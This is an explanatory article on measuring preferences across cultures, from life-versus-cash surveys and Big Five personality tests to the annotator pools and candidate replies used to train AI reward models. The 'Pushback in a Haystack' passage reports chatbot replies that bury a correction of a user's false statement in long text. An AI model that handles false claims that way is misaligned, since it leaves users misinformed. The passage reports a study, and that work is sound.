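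The choices between cash and lives were easier. To test comprehension, the researchers included one pair in which one programme was clearly better and repeated another pair later in the interview. About 95% chose the better programme, 92% gave the same answer to the repeated pair, and 88% did both. But 38% always chose to save the extra child, however many cash transfers the alternative offered. According to GiveWell, another 8% always chose the cash and 54% switched at some point.

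Redfern and colleagues estimated from the first three choices that saving a child was worth 91 cash transfers, or about 91,000 dollars. The standard error was 44, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 5 to 178 transfers. The estimates for each country were too imprecise to compare.

The largest number of families in those three choices was 105, so the estimate treats a person who refused 10,000 transfers much like one who would have accepted 200. Redfern said in a talk about the study that counting the refusals fully would make the value about 50 times higher. About half of the people who did switch did so below 30 transfers, which implies a value of less than $30,000. The average therefore depends mostly on how researchers treat the people who refused.

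A median is less sensitive to people who refused to switch, because it only requires knowing that they rank at the top. In the combined sample, the median respondent switched somewhere above 30 transfers. In Ghana, however, more than half refused, so even the median respondent has no exchange rate that the survey could measure.

When participants chose between saving people of different ages, many refused to trade and always saved the younger group, however many older people the other programme would save. In the statistical model, each life adds a fixed value, so the model could fit this pattern only by giving people over 40 a negative value, −0.71 compared with 1 for a child under five. Nobody in the interviews argued that older people's lives were bad for the community. The number itself is meaningless, but Redfern and colleagues reasonably take the result as a sign of a strong preference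 for saving the young.

### Misunderstanding or moral view?

Random guessing cannot explain why so many people refused to trade. They had to choose the extra child five times in a row, which a guesser would do about 3% of the time. But a person who looked only at the number of children would do it every time. She would also give the same answer when the interviewer repeated a question, so the consistency check could not detect her. She might have found the rest of the question too complicated or believed that nothing else mattered.

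Some refusals probably did not express a principle. In follow-up interviews, some people doubted that the cash would reach families or that families would spend it well, so they were not comparing a child's life with 1,000 dollars in a family's hands. Participants also may not have taken an offer involving 10,000 extremely poor families seriously, because few villages contain that many. GiveWell also suspects that some people did not want to seem callous in front of an interviewer. Redfern said that people tended never to switch when an earlier version asked directly whether to save a life or give cash, which is why each programme in the final version both saved children and gave cash.

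However, many participants explained their refusals clearly. One participant from Migori, Kenya, said it would be better to spend all the money on one sick child than to give everyone in the country a cash transfer. Others said the value of life could not be compared with money, sometimes for religious reasons. The comparison between countries is also evidence against misunderstanding as the main cause. Refusals were more than twice as common in Ghana as in Kenya, although Ghanaians did better on the risk questions and about as well on the checks for this task. This evidence is weak because it covers only two countries. A breakdown of refusals by schooling within each country would be more informative.

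Well-educated people also find these questions difficult. GiveWell's donors were usually reluctant to say how they would compare such outcomes, and its staff admit they are confused about how much they would pay for a 5 in 1,000 reduction in their own risk of death. So a villager who declines to name a price may understand the problem as well as they do.

Many participants argued instead that any child might grow up to lead the community or make it richer. This argument justifies valuing a child's life very highly, but it doesn't rule out comparing lives with money. Someone who believes it might accept cash instead of saving a 70-year-old, whereas someone who considers all life sacred should still refuse. IDinsight could separate these views by repeating the cash question about saving people of different ages. It could also replace the cash with something participants trusted to reach families,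 to see how many had refused because they doubted the programme.

The headline figure in IDinsight's *Measuring people's preferences* does not separate them. It values preventing the death of a child under five at $65,906, the average of about $41,000 from the payment question and $91,000 from the choices. GiveWell gave more weight to preventing deaths after seeing the results, partly for other reasons, but has since written that it does not believe the results represent a credible set of preferences. GiveWell's *IDinsight — Updated Beneficiary Preference Research and Pilots* (2025) describes a $299,083 grant to test new versions of the questions, and lists the people who never switched as one of the main problems to solve.

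## How can a failed measurement be told from a real difference?

When Ghanaians refuse to trade a child's life for any amount of cash, or Bangladeshi villagers give no more to a friend than to an acquaintance, their answers alone do not show whether the question measured their preferences. Researchers have several tests, each of which can rule out only some explanations. A team would normally start with tests that need little data, before the main survey, and then move on to those that need more.

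| Test | What it can exclude | What it cannot exclude |
|---|---|---|
| Translation checks and cognitive interviews | A word with the wrong meaning, or a question people interpret differently | Guessing in the main survey, or answers meant to please |
| Behavioural comprehension check | Failure to follow the choices or the payment | A different view of the situation, such as who owns the money |
| Second measure of the same thing | Random answers, or a fault in one format | A bias that affects both measures |
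| A variable that ought to predict the answers | Purely random answers, if the link appears | A real difference in how people live, if the link is missing |
| Adapted version in the original population | An adaptation that destroyed the effect | A problem that arises only in the new population |

None of these tests can separate a lasting preference from a response to current circumstances. Doing so would require asking the same people again at another time.

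### Checking the questions

In a back-translation, one translator translates the questionnaire into the local language and another translates it back, so that researchers can compare the result with the original. This catches plain errors but can miss words that have the right dictionary meaning but sound odd in use. Behavioral Scientist's *Helping Scientists Take Their Research Global* reports that when Besample, a company that recruits survey respondents in 42 countries, asked Indonesians whether they were male (*pria*), female or other, an unexpected number chose "other". When the company let them type an answer, many wrote something like *laki-laki*, the word young men use for themselves, because *pria* suggests an older man. A back-translator would probably have translated *pria* as "male", so the comparison would not have revealed the problem.

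Cognitive interviews are better at finding such problems. In *A practical guide to cross-cultural and multi-sited data collection*, Spake, Hassan and colleagues (2024) describe using them to pilot a survey of family life in five countries. Interviewers noted how people reacted to each question and asked why. Mothers in The Gambia laughed when asked about playing with their school-aged children. They thought children that age were too old to play with, and sat, chatted and joked with them instead. Without that explanation, an analyst might have concluded that these mothers paid their older children little attention.

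*All Human, yet Different*, a guide to cross-cultural research, recommends having people say aloud whatever comes to mind as they answer. This can reveal that a familiar word means different things to different people. Many European city-dwellers asked about "their family" would think of a partner and children, while many South-East Asian villagers would include in-laws and other relatives. But what a few people say to an attentive interviewer is weak evidence of how many others will guess when they are tired.

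In a behavioural comprehension check, the respondent has to do something that makes sense only if she has understood, such as choosing an option that is better in every way. The check covers only the part of the task it tests, as a study of personality in the Bolivian Amazon shows.

### The Big Five among the Tsimane

Personality questionnaires include several questions about each trait, so researchers can check which answers go together. The best-known ones measure the Big Five: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and emotional stability (or its opposite, neuroticism). Factor analysis groups questions whose answers rise and fall together, and in American samples it usually produces one group for each of these traits. Some psychologists consider the five traits universal.

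Gurven, von Rueden and colleagues, in *How Universal Is the Big Five?* (2013), gave a Big Five personality questionnaire to 632 Tsimane adults, who averaged 1.2 years of schooling. The Tsimane language has no word for "art", so the translators listed playing music, singing, telling stories and drawing. They dropped a question about having an active imagination because they found no expression that people understood consistently. An interviewer read out the remaining 43 questions and showed a five-point scale with drawings of a person, from just the legs at 1 to the whole body at 5. Everyone passed a comprehension test on the scale.

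The five groups did not appear. A congruence coefficient measures how closely the groupings in two populations match. A value of 1 is a perfect match, and 0.90 is a common threshold for a good one. The Tsimane answers had an average congruence of 0.62 with those of American students. Passing the scale test did not ensure that people understood the statements as intended. "Is reserved" is meant to indicate introversion, but Tsimane who called themselves reserved also tended to call themselves talkative. Gurven and his co-authors think the Tsimane took "reserved" to mean not boastful.

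The researchers also questioned 34 people again about a year later. The two sets of scores had an average correlation of 0.43, compared with about 0.65 among Western adults. In another 430 interviews, people rated their husbands or wives, and these ratings matched the American pattern even less well (0.56).

Finally, the interviewer rated how shy each person seemed. As expected, people with higher extraversion scores seemed less shy, with a correlation of −0.58. But the correlation was also −0.51 for openness, −0.50 for agreeableness and −0.43 for conscientiousness. Random answers would not have predicted shyness, so the questionnaire was measuring something, but it did not distinguish well between the traits. The interviewer had also just heard each person's answers, which may have influenced his ratings.

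Gurven and colleagues argue that Tsimane personality really has a different structure, with getting on well with others and working hard as its two main dimensions. Similar dimensions appeared when people rated themselves and when they rated their spouses, with congruence of about 0.9. This is good evidence that people weren't guessing, but weaker evidence that they understood the questions as intended, because if everyone takes "reserved" to mean modest, they will use it that way about their spouses too.

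Schooling did not bring the answers closer to the American pattern. Congruence was 0.58 among people who had attended school and 0.63 among those who had not. But few of these people had much schooling, and all lived in Tsimane villages, so the comparison cannot show what effect secondary school or university would have.

### Agreeing with everything

One suspect in such cases is acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says. Suppose *T* is how calm a person is and *A* is her tendency to agree, both compared with the average. Her answer to "I stay relaxed under stress" is then *T* + *A*, and her answer to "I get nervous easily" is −*T* + *A*. Researchers reverse the second answer so that a high score means calm, which gives *T* − *A*. If *T* and *A* are unrelated, the covariance of the two scores, which has the same sign as their correlation, is

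Cov(*T* + *A*, *T* − *A*) = Var(*T*) − Var(*A*)

If people differ more in how readily they agree than in how calm they are, two questions about calmness will be negatively correlated when agreeing means a high score on one and a low score on the other. Two questions about unrelated traits will be positively correlated if agreeing means a high score on both.

Pairs of opposite statements also allow a correction. On a scale where 5 means "strongly agree", a person who gives 5 to "relaxed" and 4 to "nervous" has an average of 4.5, but answers to opposite statements should average 3. Subtracting the extra 1.5 from both leaves 3.5 and 2.5, which suggests the person is slightly more relaxed than nervous.

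*Challenges to capture the big five personality traits in non-WEIRD populations* (Laajaj, Macours and colleagues, 2019) applied a correction of this kind to surveys from 23 low- and middle-income countries. Before the correction, there were 17 cases in which a question was negatively correlated with others about the same trait, and afterwards there was only one. Acquiescence therefore explained nearly all of these negative correlations. People with weaker reading skills were more likely to agree with contradictory statements. Even after the correction, the answers usually did not form the expected five groups.

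The Tsimane results are similar. Tsimane answers were on average 0.23 points too high on the five-point scale, about the same as those of Germans with little or no formal education in an earlier study (0.25) and higher than those of highly educated Germans (0.11). After correcting for this, the average congruence was 0.60, roughly the same as before. Removing the 16 reverse-worded questions raised it to 0.76.

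That improvement is hard to interpret. The reverse-worded questions may have confused people, in which case removing them helped. But removing them also makes a person who agrees with everything look consistent. Laajaj and colleagues also point out that congruence tends to be higher when there are fewer questions per trait.

### The same countries, face to face and online

Laajaj's team also compared two kinds of sample from the same 14 countries. One came from World Bank surveys, mostly of city residents, in which interviewers asked the questions face to face. The other came from 198,356 volunteers who filled in a questionnaire on a website that told them about their personality. The team used the same 15 questions for both, three per trait, and corrected both for acquiescence.

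| | Face to face | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Average congruence with the American pattern | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| Countries where all 15 questions grouped as expected | 1 of 14 | 10 of 14 |
| Congruence in Colombia | 0.72 | 0.97 |
| Congruence in Kenya | 0.71 | 0.86 |
| Congruence in Sri Lanka | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| Respondents with college education | 25% | 81% |

The online answers matched the American pattern better than the face-to-face answers did everywhere except Sri Lanka. Laajaj and colleagues conclude that cultural differences are unlikely to be the main reason for the poor face-to-face results. The comparison makes it hard to argue that Kenyans or Colombians in general have a different personality structure. But the online respondents had chosen to take a personality test, and the website offered it only in English, Spanish, German and Dutch. A graduate in Nairobi who takes such a test in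 English may have more in common with an American student than with most other Kenyans, so culture could still matter among people the website did not reach.

Differences in education did not explain the gap well. When the researchers kept only the face-to-face respondents with some college education, average congruence stayed at 0.73. Regions with lower literacy had less of the expected structure, but this relationship was no longer significant after controlling for differences between countries.

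Interviewers had some influence on the personality scores. In a Kenyan survey that assigned interviewers to respondents at random, the interviewer's identity explained 9% of the variation in scores. In a similar survey in Colombia, it explained 3%. Perhaps some interviewers react more warmly to certain answers, or choose a number themselves when a respondent replies in her own words.

To test the interview format, the researchers randomly assigned 330 Colombian farmers to answer either face to face or on paper. All the indicators were better on paper, but no difference was statistically significant, and even the paper answers were worse than the online ones. In a German experiment, the five groups appeared with both formats. Face-to-face interviewing therefore does not always hide the structure, though it may do more harm among people with less schooling. The Colombian farmers had all completed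 primary school, so the experiment could not include people who were unable to read the questions.

Random answers are also an incomplete explanation. In the American comparison sample, the average correlation was 0.45 between questions about the same trait and 0.10 between questions about different traits. In the surveys from poorer countries, the figures were 0.22 and 0.09. If randomness alone had halved the first figure, it should have roughly halved the second too, to about 0.05. Something else, such as interviewers' influence or respondents' wish to make a good impression, was probably linking answers to questions about different traits.

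The American sample served as a check in the original population. All 15 questions grouped as expected there, so the questionnaire was not simply too short. But the Americans filled it in themselves, so this check could not detect problems that arise when an interviewer reads the questions aloud.

These results also help to interpret why conscientiousness did not significantly predict income in 10 of the 14 countries, although conscientious people tend to earn more in American research. Being organised and hard-working may matter less where people face more obstacles outside their control, or the questions may not have measured conscientiousness. The evidence supports the second explanation, because the conscientiousness questions most often grouped with questions about other traits. Emotional stability was the most clearly distinct trait, and it predicted income more consistently. Laajaj's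 team could not identify a single cause of the poor measurement, but they had good reason not to conclude that conscientiousness is unimportant for earnings in these countries.

### The three levels of measurement invariance

Matching groups of questions are only the first level of measurement invariance. To define the other two, researchers describe each answer with a line:

answer = *a* + *b* × attitude + error

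The intercept, *a*, is the expected answer of someone whose attitude is zero. The loading, *b*, is how much the expected answer rises when the attitude rises by one unit. Suppose researchers measure generosity in a town and a village by asking people to rate several statements from 0 to 10. In the town, the statement "I help neighbours who ask" has an *a* of 2 and a *b* of 1. The table shows what two people would answer, ignoring error, if the village differed from the town in one of these numbers.

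| | Generosity of 2 | Generosity of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Town (*a* = 2, *b* = 1) | 4 | 6 |
| Village with a lower loading (*a* = 2, *b* = 0.5) | 3 | 4 |
| Village with a higher intercept (*a* = 4, *b* = 1) | 6 | 8 |

Configural invariance means that the same statements belong together in both places, as they would in all three rows. This is enough to say that both populations have something like generosity, but not to compare how generous they are.

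Metric invariance means the loadings are also equal. It fails in the second row, where the same difference in generosity produces half the difference in answers. In the third row it holds, so researchers could compare, for example, how strongly generosity is related to income in the two places. But they could not compare averages, because villagers answer two points higher than equally generous townspeople.

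To compare averages, researchers need scalar invariance, in which the intercepts are equal too. This is the hardest level to reach. *The Big Five and Big Two personality factors in Mongolia* cites a study of a short Big Five questionnaire in 19 countries that found good configural and acceptable metric invariance, but not full scalar invariance. The questionnaire was also less reliable in countries with lower educational achievement. A scoping review, *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures*, reports a study of another Big Five questionnaire that found metric invariance across 31 countries for every trait except neuroticism. Researchers could use such data to study what correlates with extraversion in each country, but they would need scalar invariance to rank countries by average extraversion.

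A statistical test of invariance can also miss a problem that affects every statement equally. If villagers added two points to all their answers, the result would look like a real difference in average generosity, because the test can only detect a shift that is larger for some statements than for others. Reverse-worded statements help with acquiescence, because someone who agrees with everything will accept both "I am generous" and "I am selfish". They do not help when people exaggerate their generosity, because those people will reject "I am selfish" as firmly as they accept "I am generous". A single self-rating, such as willingness to take risks from 0 to 10, cannot be tested for invariance this way because there are no other answers to compare it with.

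### Anchoring vignettes

An anchoring vignette can help with a single self-rating. The researcher asks people to rate themselves and then an imaginary person on the same scale: "Amina has saved one month's income. She puts half of it into her cousin's new shop, which may fail. How willing is she to take risks, from 0 to 10?"

Suppose a student rates herself 6 and Amina 4, while a farmer rates himself 7 and Amina 9. The farmer's self-rating is higher than the student's, but he considers himself more cautious than Amina, while the student considers herself bolder than Amina. If both have the same idea of Amina, the student is more willing to take risks. The raw self-ratings gave the opposite order because the farmer uses higher numbers for everyone.

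This works only if people apply the scale to Amina as they do to themselves. Someone who thinks it rude to boast may give herself a low number and Amina an honest one. Respondents must also see Amina's situation the same way as each other. Gambling half a month's income may seem modest to a student whose parents can help her but reckless to a farmer with nobody to borrow from.

With one vignette, the researcher learns only whether people rate themselves below, level with or above Amina. Adding a second woman, who keeps all her savings at home, would give a finer scale. It would also check comprehension, because anyone who rates the second woman as more willing to take risks than Amina has probably misunderstood. But vignettes make the interview longer and require people to imagine a stranger and give her a number. For respondents who already have trouble with scales, vignettes could add as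 much confusion as they remove.

### Dropping people from the sample

After these checks, researchers still have to decide whether to drop people whose answers look wrong. Suppose 60% of a population is schooled, and 10% of them answer a price list inconsistently, compared with 50% of the less schooled. Dropping the inconsistent respondents leaves 54 schooled and 20 less schooled people out of every 100, so the less schooled fall from 40% to 27% of the sample.

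Excluding inconsistent respondents can then shift the result towards the views of schooled people. If 30% of schooled people and 60% of less schooled people prefer a nearby clinic to a cheaper one, the true figure for the population is 42%. Excluding the inconsistent respondents would give 38%, while keeping them would give 41% if they chose between the clinics at random. The error from keeping everyone can be larger, though. If 90% of less schooled people preferred the nearby clinic, the true figure would be 54%, but the researcher would find about 46% after excluding the inconsistent respondents and about 47% after keeping them.

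Weighting can restore the original proportions. In this example, each remaining less-schooled person would count twice. That gives the right answer if the people dropped from a group had the same preferences as those who stayed. They may not have, particularly if the consistent respondents had the most schooling in that group. Researchers can at least report how many people they dropped at each level of schooling, and give the results with and without them.

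Online surveys, including the one on delay discounting in 61 countries, often drop people who fail an attention check. Besample's founder argues in Behavioral Scientist that outside Western countries, such failures often come from a language barrier or little experience of studies. She reports an analysis in which respondents with weaker English could fail attention checks but still give high-quality answers to other questions. Her company recruits these respondents for researchers, so she has an interest in the conclusion, and it needs independent confirmation. Researchers can test her argument in their own surveys by repeating a question and checking whether people who fail the attention check answer less consistently than those who pass.

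Technical rules can have a similar effect. Researchers sometimes discard answers that share an internet address, assuming they come from one person, but mobile operators may give hundreds or thousands of phones the same address. Requiring a computer would exclude most people in some countries and favour richer city-dwellers.

### Identical procedures or equivalent meaning

If a research team keeps everything identical in every country, a difference in results cannot come from a difference in procedure. But the same words and materials may mean different things in different countries. *All Human, yet Different* warns that copying a procedure is likely to make results less comparable, and suggests sometimes testing the same idea with different materials. A difference in results could then come from the materials.

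Spake's team standardised recruitment and interviewing with a 71-page manual, but used local examples in the questions. Focus groups in the United States mentioned sharing car journeys as an important form of help with childcare, but this was irrelevant in the other four countries. The team also removed some agree-disagree questions that people did not understand in some places and that produced little variation in answers in others. They recommend piloting the questionnaire in several countries before finalising it, because a change that helps in one may cause problems in another.

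Some researchers go further and build a separate questionnaire from the local language, such as the one for Khoekhoegowab speakers in *The Khoekhoegowab Personality Inventory*. The paper's introduction notes that the Big Five personality traits came from studies of words for personality in the United States, Germany and the Netherlands, whose languages are closely related. Later studies in other languages often tested only for those five traits, so they would not have found a different set. A local questionnaire avoids this problem, but its scores have no direct equivalent elsewhere, so it is better for comparing people within one place than across places.

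The choice therefore depends on what the researchers want to compare. They can use rice in one country and money in another to test whether generosity falls with social distance in each, as long as both versions let people show a preference for those close to them. If they want to know whether it falls twice as fast in one country as in the other, they need scores that mean the same thing in both.

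If people in both populations can manage the original version, researchers can measure the effect of adapting it by randomly assigning people in each population to one version or the other. In the earlier example, 30% of students and 45% of farmers took the smaller sum today. If 30% of students and 32% of farmers did so with an adapted version, most of the gap would depend on the procedure. If the figures were still 30% and 45%, the details the team had changed would be unlikely to explain the gap. Even then, the farmers might not trust the researchers to come back with the money in a month, which could affect answers to both versions equally.

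## Whose preferences are collected to train AI systems, and how?

AI developers pay annotators to compare chatbot replies. The developers then fit a reward model to the annotators' choices and train the chatbot to give answers that the reward model scores highly.

Companies reveal little about who their annotators are. Juzek and Ward (2025) complain in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* that all the major companies obscure the details of the process and that many of the datasets are not public. Most of the evidence therefore comes from datasets that companies and universities have released, which may differ from those used to train commercial chatbots.

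### What an annotator does

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes how annotators compare chatbot replies for a dataset from the chip company Nvidia. Each annotator reads a conversation between a user and a chatbot, followed by two possible replies to the user's last message. She rates one reply as slightly better, better or much better than the other, or reports that neither is valid, but she cannot call it a tie. She then explains her choice in 10 to 50 English words. She may search the internet to check facts but may not ask a chatbot for help.

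The conversations average about 2,600 characters and each reply about 1,700, so comparing two replies means reading roughly 6,000 characters, or about 1,000 words of English. People with little schooling in Tanzania gave useful answers when they compared short descriptions of health problems, but that is weak evidence that they could compare chatbot replies of this length.

The task also requires skills other than reading. Nvidia's questions came from other people's conversations with chatbots, so an annotator who has never needed a spreadsheet formula may have to imagine what would help someone who does. She has to spot mistakes, decide how much they matter compared with clarity or tone, and combine these judgments into one verdict. She also has to rate how strong her preference is, which resembles answering on the agree-disagree scales that caused so much trouble in Sierra Leone and Nepal.

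Even people who can do all this may use the scale differently. In the English-language and coding parts of the Nvidia data, the scores cluster around "better" for one reply or the other, while in the multilingual part they cluster around no difference. Scale AI supplied the annotators for the English-language and coding parts, and Translated supplied those for the multilingual part. Wang and colleagues suspect that the contractors trained people to give stronger or more cautious judgements, or that the multilingual questions were easier and produced more similar replies. Someone who took the scores at face value might wrongly conclude that speakers of other languages care less about which answer they get.

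Readers can also miss the part of a long answer that matters. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) reports an experiment with 300 people on Prolific, a website for paid studies. Participants rated the accuracy of a false statement, read a chatbot's reply to a student who had repeated it, and rated the statement again. Replies to such questions averaged 47 lines, of which only two or three disputed the statement. Even when the reply clearly called the statement false, English speakers rated the statement inaccurate only 47% of the time, and German speakers 44%. The researchers had asked them to look for useful search terms, so annotators told to check facts would probably do better. But these participants were experienced Prolific users reading in their first language.

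### Who is asked

Anthropic's HH, a widely used early dataset from 2022, contains 169,352 English comparisons by 115 people, an average of nearly 1,500 per person. Newer datasets include many more people.

PRISM, which Kirk and colleagues released in 2024, contains the preferences of 1,500 crowdworkers in 75 countries, including samples matched to the census in the United States and the United Kingdom. Meta's Community Alignment dataset covers the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* as the largest open multilingual dataset of this kind.

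| | PRISM | HelpSteer3-Preference | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators | 1,500 | over 6,400 | 3,603 |
| Countries | 75 | 77, including regions | 5 |
| Size | 27,172 comparisons | 40,476 pairs of replies, each with 3 to 5 annotators | 233,319 comparisons |
| Share not in English | 1% | about 20% | 66% |

A preference dataset can draw annotators from many countries and still not include a wide range of people. PRISM's annotators all spoke English, a language known mainly by educated people in many countries. The multilingual part of the Nvidia data covers 13 languages, and Chinese accounts for 30% of it. The 13 include no African or South Asian languages and no Arabic.

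Community Alignment covers fewer countries but does more to balance its annotators within each one. A subset of 2,215 annotators is balanced by age, gender and ethnicity in all five countries. The subset is not balanced by education, so the Indian annotators, for example, could match India's population on all three characteristics and still have far more schooling.

Critics often object that annotators come mainly from rich Western countries, but Juzek and Ward note that technology companies often recruit them in Africa and other poorer regions. Both may be right about different datasets. But hiring English-speaking graduates in Nairobi would make the annotators more varied by nationality without including people like the Kibera residents who never attended secondary school.

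### What PRISM's annotators wrote

PRISM also asked people to describe, in two to five sentences, how an AI system should behave. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) classified all 1,500 answers by the values they mentioned. Truthfulness came up in 49% of them, and most other values in less than a quarter.

The people who wanted truthfulness meant different things by it. Some asked for sources, some for expert opinion, and some for unpopular views. People also disagreed about whether a chatbot should seem human and how strict its safety rules should be. Many distinguished between what it should do by default and what it should do on request. A choice between two replies would not show any of this. If an annotator prefers the reply with more references, a developer cannot tell whether she trusts experts or wants to check their claims herself.

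These answers averaged only 40 words, so they show what came to mind first, and people may also care about values they left out. When a second researcher independently classified a tenth of the answers, agreement was only moderate (a kappa of 0.49, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect). The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but the answers still show that people meant different things by truthfulness.

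### Who votes in the chatbot arena

On the website Chatbot Arena, visitors type a question, see answers from two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better one. The votes mainly serve to rank chatbots, but developers care a lot about the rankings. Zahra, Sk. and Chung (2026), in *Whose Facts Count?*, checked the language of 600 conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million conversations from the site. English, the language of an estimated 25.9% of the world's internet users, accounted for 76.3% of the conversations. Chinese, the language of an estimated 19.4%, accounted for 1.8%. Arabic, Hindi and Indonesian each appeared once.

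The sample contains conversations rather than votes and was collected in 2023, so the figures may not describe today's voters. Language is also an imperfect guide to a person's background, because many native Hindi speakers would type their questions in English. Still, the gap is too large to be sampling error. The comparison also leaves out people who are not online, probably including most adults who cannot read.

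### Answers too similar to reveal a preference

Recruiting different people is not enough if the answers they choose from are all alike. Zhang and colleagues give the example of someone who tells a chatbot that she is struggling with a loss. Some people would prefer a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If every candidate reply is secular, the data cannot show this difference.

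To find out how common this problem is, the team wrote 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or help with writing. They prepared three replies to each prompt, two expressing opposite values and one balanced. Most of the prompts concerned one of two contrasts that political scientists use to compare countries. The first is between religious or traditional values and secular ones. The second is between "survival" values, which put economic and physical security first, and "self-expression" values, which put individual freedom first.

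The polling company YouGov then surveyed 15,000 people in the same five countries. This sample, unlike the annotators, was also representative by education. For each of 20 prompts, people chose among the three prepared replies and an ordinary one from Llama, Meta's language model. The researchers scored a traditional or survival reply as 0, a balanced reply as 0.5 and a secular or self-expression reply as 1, and averaged each person's choices. Most averages were near the middle, but every country had a substantial number of people on each side of both contrasts.

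The team also had 21 language models answer the same prompts freely. In English, nearly all the models' averages were on the secular and self-expression side. Only 41% of the human scores fell within the range the models covered.

Some of the variation among people may be noise. Each person's score for one contrast is based on about seven prompts at most, so someone who picked replies at random would often score far from the middle. Random picking could make people look more varied than they are and the match with the models look worse. It does not affect the finding that the models' replies lack variety, because that was measured without human answers.

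Developers usually produce the candidates by asking a model the same question several times and letting chance vary the wording. If each reply has a probability *q* of being traditional, the probability that a set of four includes at least one is

1 − (1 − *q*)<sup>4</sup>

In the experiment, this happened in 15% of sets on average. If all questions were alike, *q* would be about 4%, and an annotator would have to read about 23 replies to have a 60% chance of seeing at least one traditional reply. Making the model's word choice more random did not reliably help.

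Zhang and colleagues instead asked the model to write four replies at once that "represent diverse values", a method they call negatively correlated sampling. Writing the replies together let the model avoid repeating itself. The share of sets with at least one traditional reply rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with at least one survival reply rose from 30% to 53%, although the researchers had not specifically asked for either.

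A second experiment tested whether this variety mattered for training. The researchers had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, simulate an annotator who always prefers one kind of value, and trained two Llama models on its choices. With the usual candidates, the trained models did little better than chance at producing the preferred kind of reply, even when the candidates came from 21 different models. Models trained on choices among the more varied candidates beat the original models about 70 to 90% of the time in most tests. The simulated annotator made some errors, but it made the choices in every condition, so the difference came from the candidates. A real annotator with a clear and consistent preference would have had the same difficulty expressing it by choosing among the usual candidates.

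The rice task in Bangladesh had a similar limitation, because it could not detect people who would make only a very small sacrifice. In both cases the answers look complete because everyone chose something.

For Community Alignment, Meta used three replies generated together and one ordinary Llama reply in the first round of each conversation. This reveals some common preferences, but the range of values on offer depends on what the model produces when asked for diverse values. The instruction also does not ask for different lengths or reading levels, so someone who would much rather have two plain sentences may still have to choose between four long replies.

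### Education and screening

Annotators are likely to have more schooling than the people they are supposed to represent because of the requirements they must meet. For the Nvidia data, annotators needed a relevant degree to judge scientific questions, experience as software engineers to judge code, and fluency in the language to judge multilingual conversations. Such requirements are sensible for checking whether an answer is correct, but harder to justify for finding out which answer most people would find helpful.

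Meta hired its annotators through a data-labelling platform and paid them between 28 and 90 dollars an hour, depending on their country and level of education. They went through training and attention tests, and reviewers checked their written explanations. Someone must have recorded each annotator's education to set their pay, so it would be possible to compare annotators' choices by level of education.

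*Pushback in a Haystack* shows how education can distort a comparison between languages. The researchers recruited 100 speakers each of English, German and Chinese. The Chinese speakers had the most education on average, followed by the German and then the English speakers. The researchers tried to balance the groups but could not find enough Chinese speakers on Prolific. They also required a record of approved work on the site, gave the instructions only in English, and had the Chinese speakers copy a line of a Tang dynasty poem by hand to prove they were not bots.

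English and German speakers changed their minds reliably only when a reply called the false statement wrong outright. Chinese speakers did so only when the reply first praised or confirmed the statement and then cast doubt on it indirectly. This could reflect a cultural difference in how people take criticism, but the groups also differed in education and saw different statements. The experiment measured beliefs rather than preferences, but anyone who compares annotators by language on such a platform has the same difficulty separating culture from other differences between the groups.

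Screening during a study can remove far more people than the entry requirements suggest. Juzek and Ward studied whether annotators favour words that chatbots tend to overuse, such as "underscore". To imitate the workforce that companies hire, they recruited 400 people through Prolific from countries in the Global South where English is widely used. The participants compared pairs of scientific abstracts of about 105 words each, one of which contained more of these words. Bangladesh was eligible, but 90% of the participants were in Africa and 10% in Southeast Asia, so almost none could have been from South Asia.

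| Reason for removal | People |
|---|---|
| Completed fewer than 10 of the 25 pairs | 11 |
| Failed the attention check | 158 |
| Answered too fast on five or more pairs | 18 |
| Total removed | 187 of 400 (47%) |

The attention check was two pairs with an instruction in the middle of the text to click the left button. Someone who clicked at random would get both right a quarter of the time. If all 158 people who failed were clicking at random, about 50 others probably did the same and passed by luck, though the speed limit would have caught some of them. That limit was lenient, set at 40% of the minimum time that earlier research suggests people need to read a text, or roughly 15 seconds for a pair.

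As in other online surveys, some of the people who failed may have been slow readers of English rather than careless. Juzek and Ward included two pairs to test language proficiency but did not use them in any of their three rules for removing people. They describe the overall rate as in line with earlier online studies, and they had no comparison group from richer countries, so the result is not evidence that African participants are less careful than others.

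Those who remained chose the abstract with more of the overused words 52.4% of the time. Juzek and Ward call this preference highly significant, but their main test treats all 4,039 choices as independent, although each person made up to 20. They also ran a model that accounts for differences between people and between abstracts, but the significant result they report from it is a difference from zero, not from 50%. That model's figures give a 95% confidence interval of about 49% to 55%, so the participants may have had no preference.

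Checks for AI-written answers can also remove answers written by people. In *Lessons Without Borders?*, Wu and Piper (2026) asked Prolific users in 14 countries to write the moral of a story. They discarded and replaced about 12% of the answers because these were too similar to answers from language models. They acknowledge that this could favour answers that sound unlike a chatbot's. It might also remove answers from people who express a common idea in a stock phrase, such as a proverb.

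Researchers may also remove individual judgements after annotation. Wang and colleagues kept only the three closest scores for each pair of replies. If five annotators gave 2, 2, 3, −2 and −3, where a positive number means that the second reply is better, the team would keep the first three scores, round their average to 2, and discard the scores of the two annotators who preferred the first reply. If even the three closest scores differed by more than two points, the team dropped the pair, reasoning that the question was too subjective or that annotators had missed something.

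The remaining scores agree closely (weighted kappa 0.89), which Wang and colleagues attribute partly to the filtering. Removing outliers probably improves the data when a question has a correct answer, but when the question is about tone or values, it may exclude people who understood the task but hold a minority view.

### People who read little

None of these studies tests whether people who read little can do the annotation task, or whether they would choose different answers from people with more schooling. Meta's survey of 15,000 people comes closest because its samples were representative by education. But each participant had to get through 20 prompts with four replies each, and the main analysis compares people to language models rather than comparing people with different amounts of schooling to each other.

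Consultations about how AI should behave need not involve long replies. Anthropic trains its models partly with a written list of principles, one of which is to choose the reply least likely to offend a non-Western audience. To apply it, a model has to predict what such an audience would think. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale looked for attempts to let the public help write such principles and found only one, limited to people in the United States.

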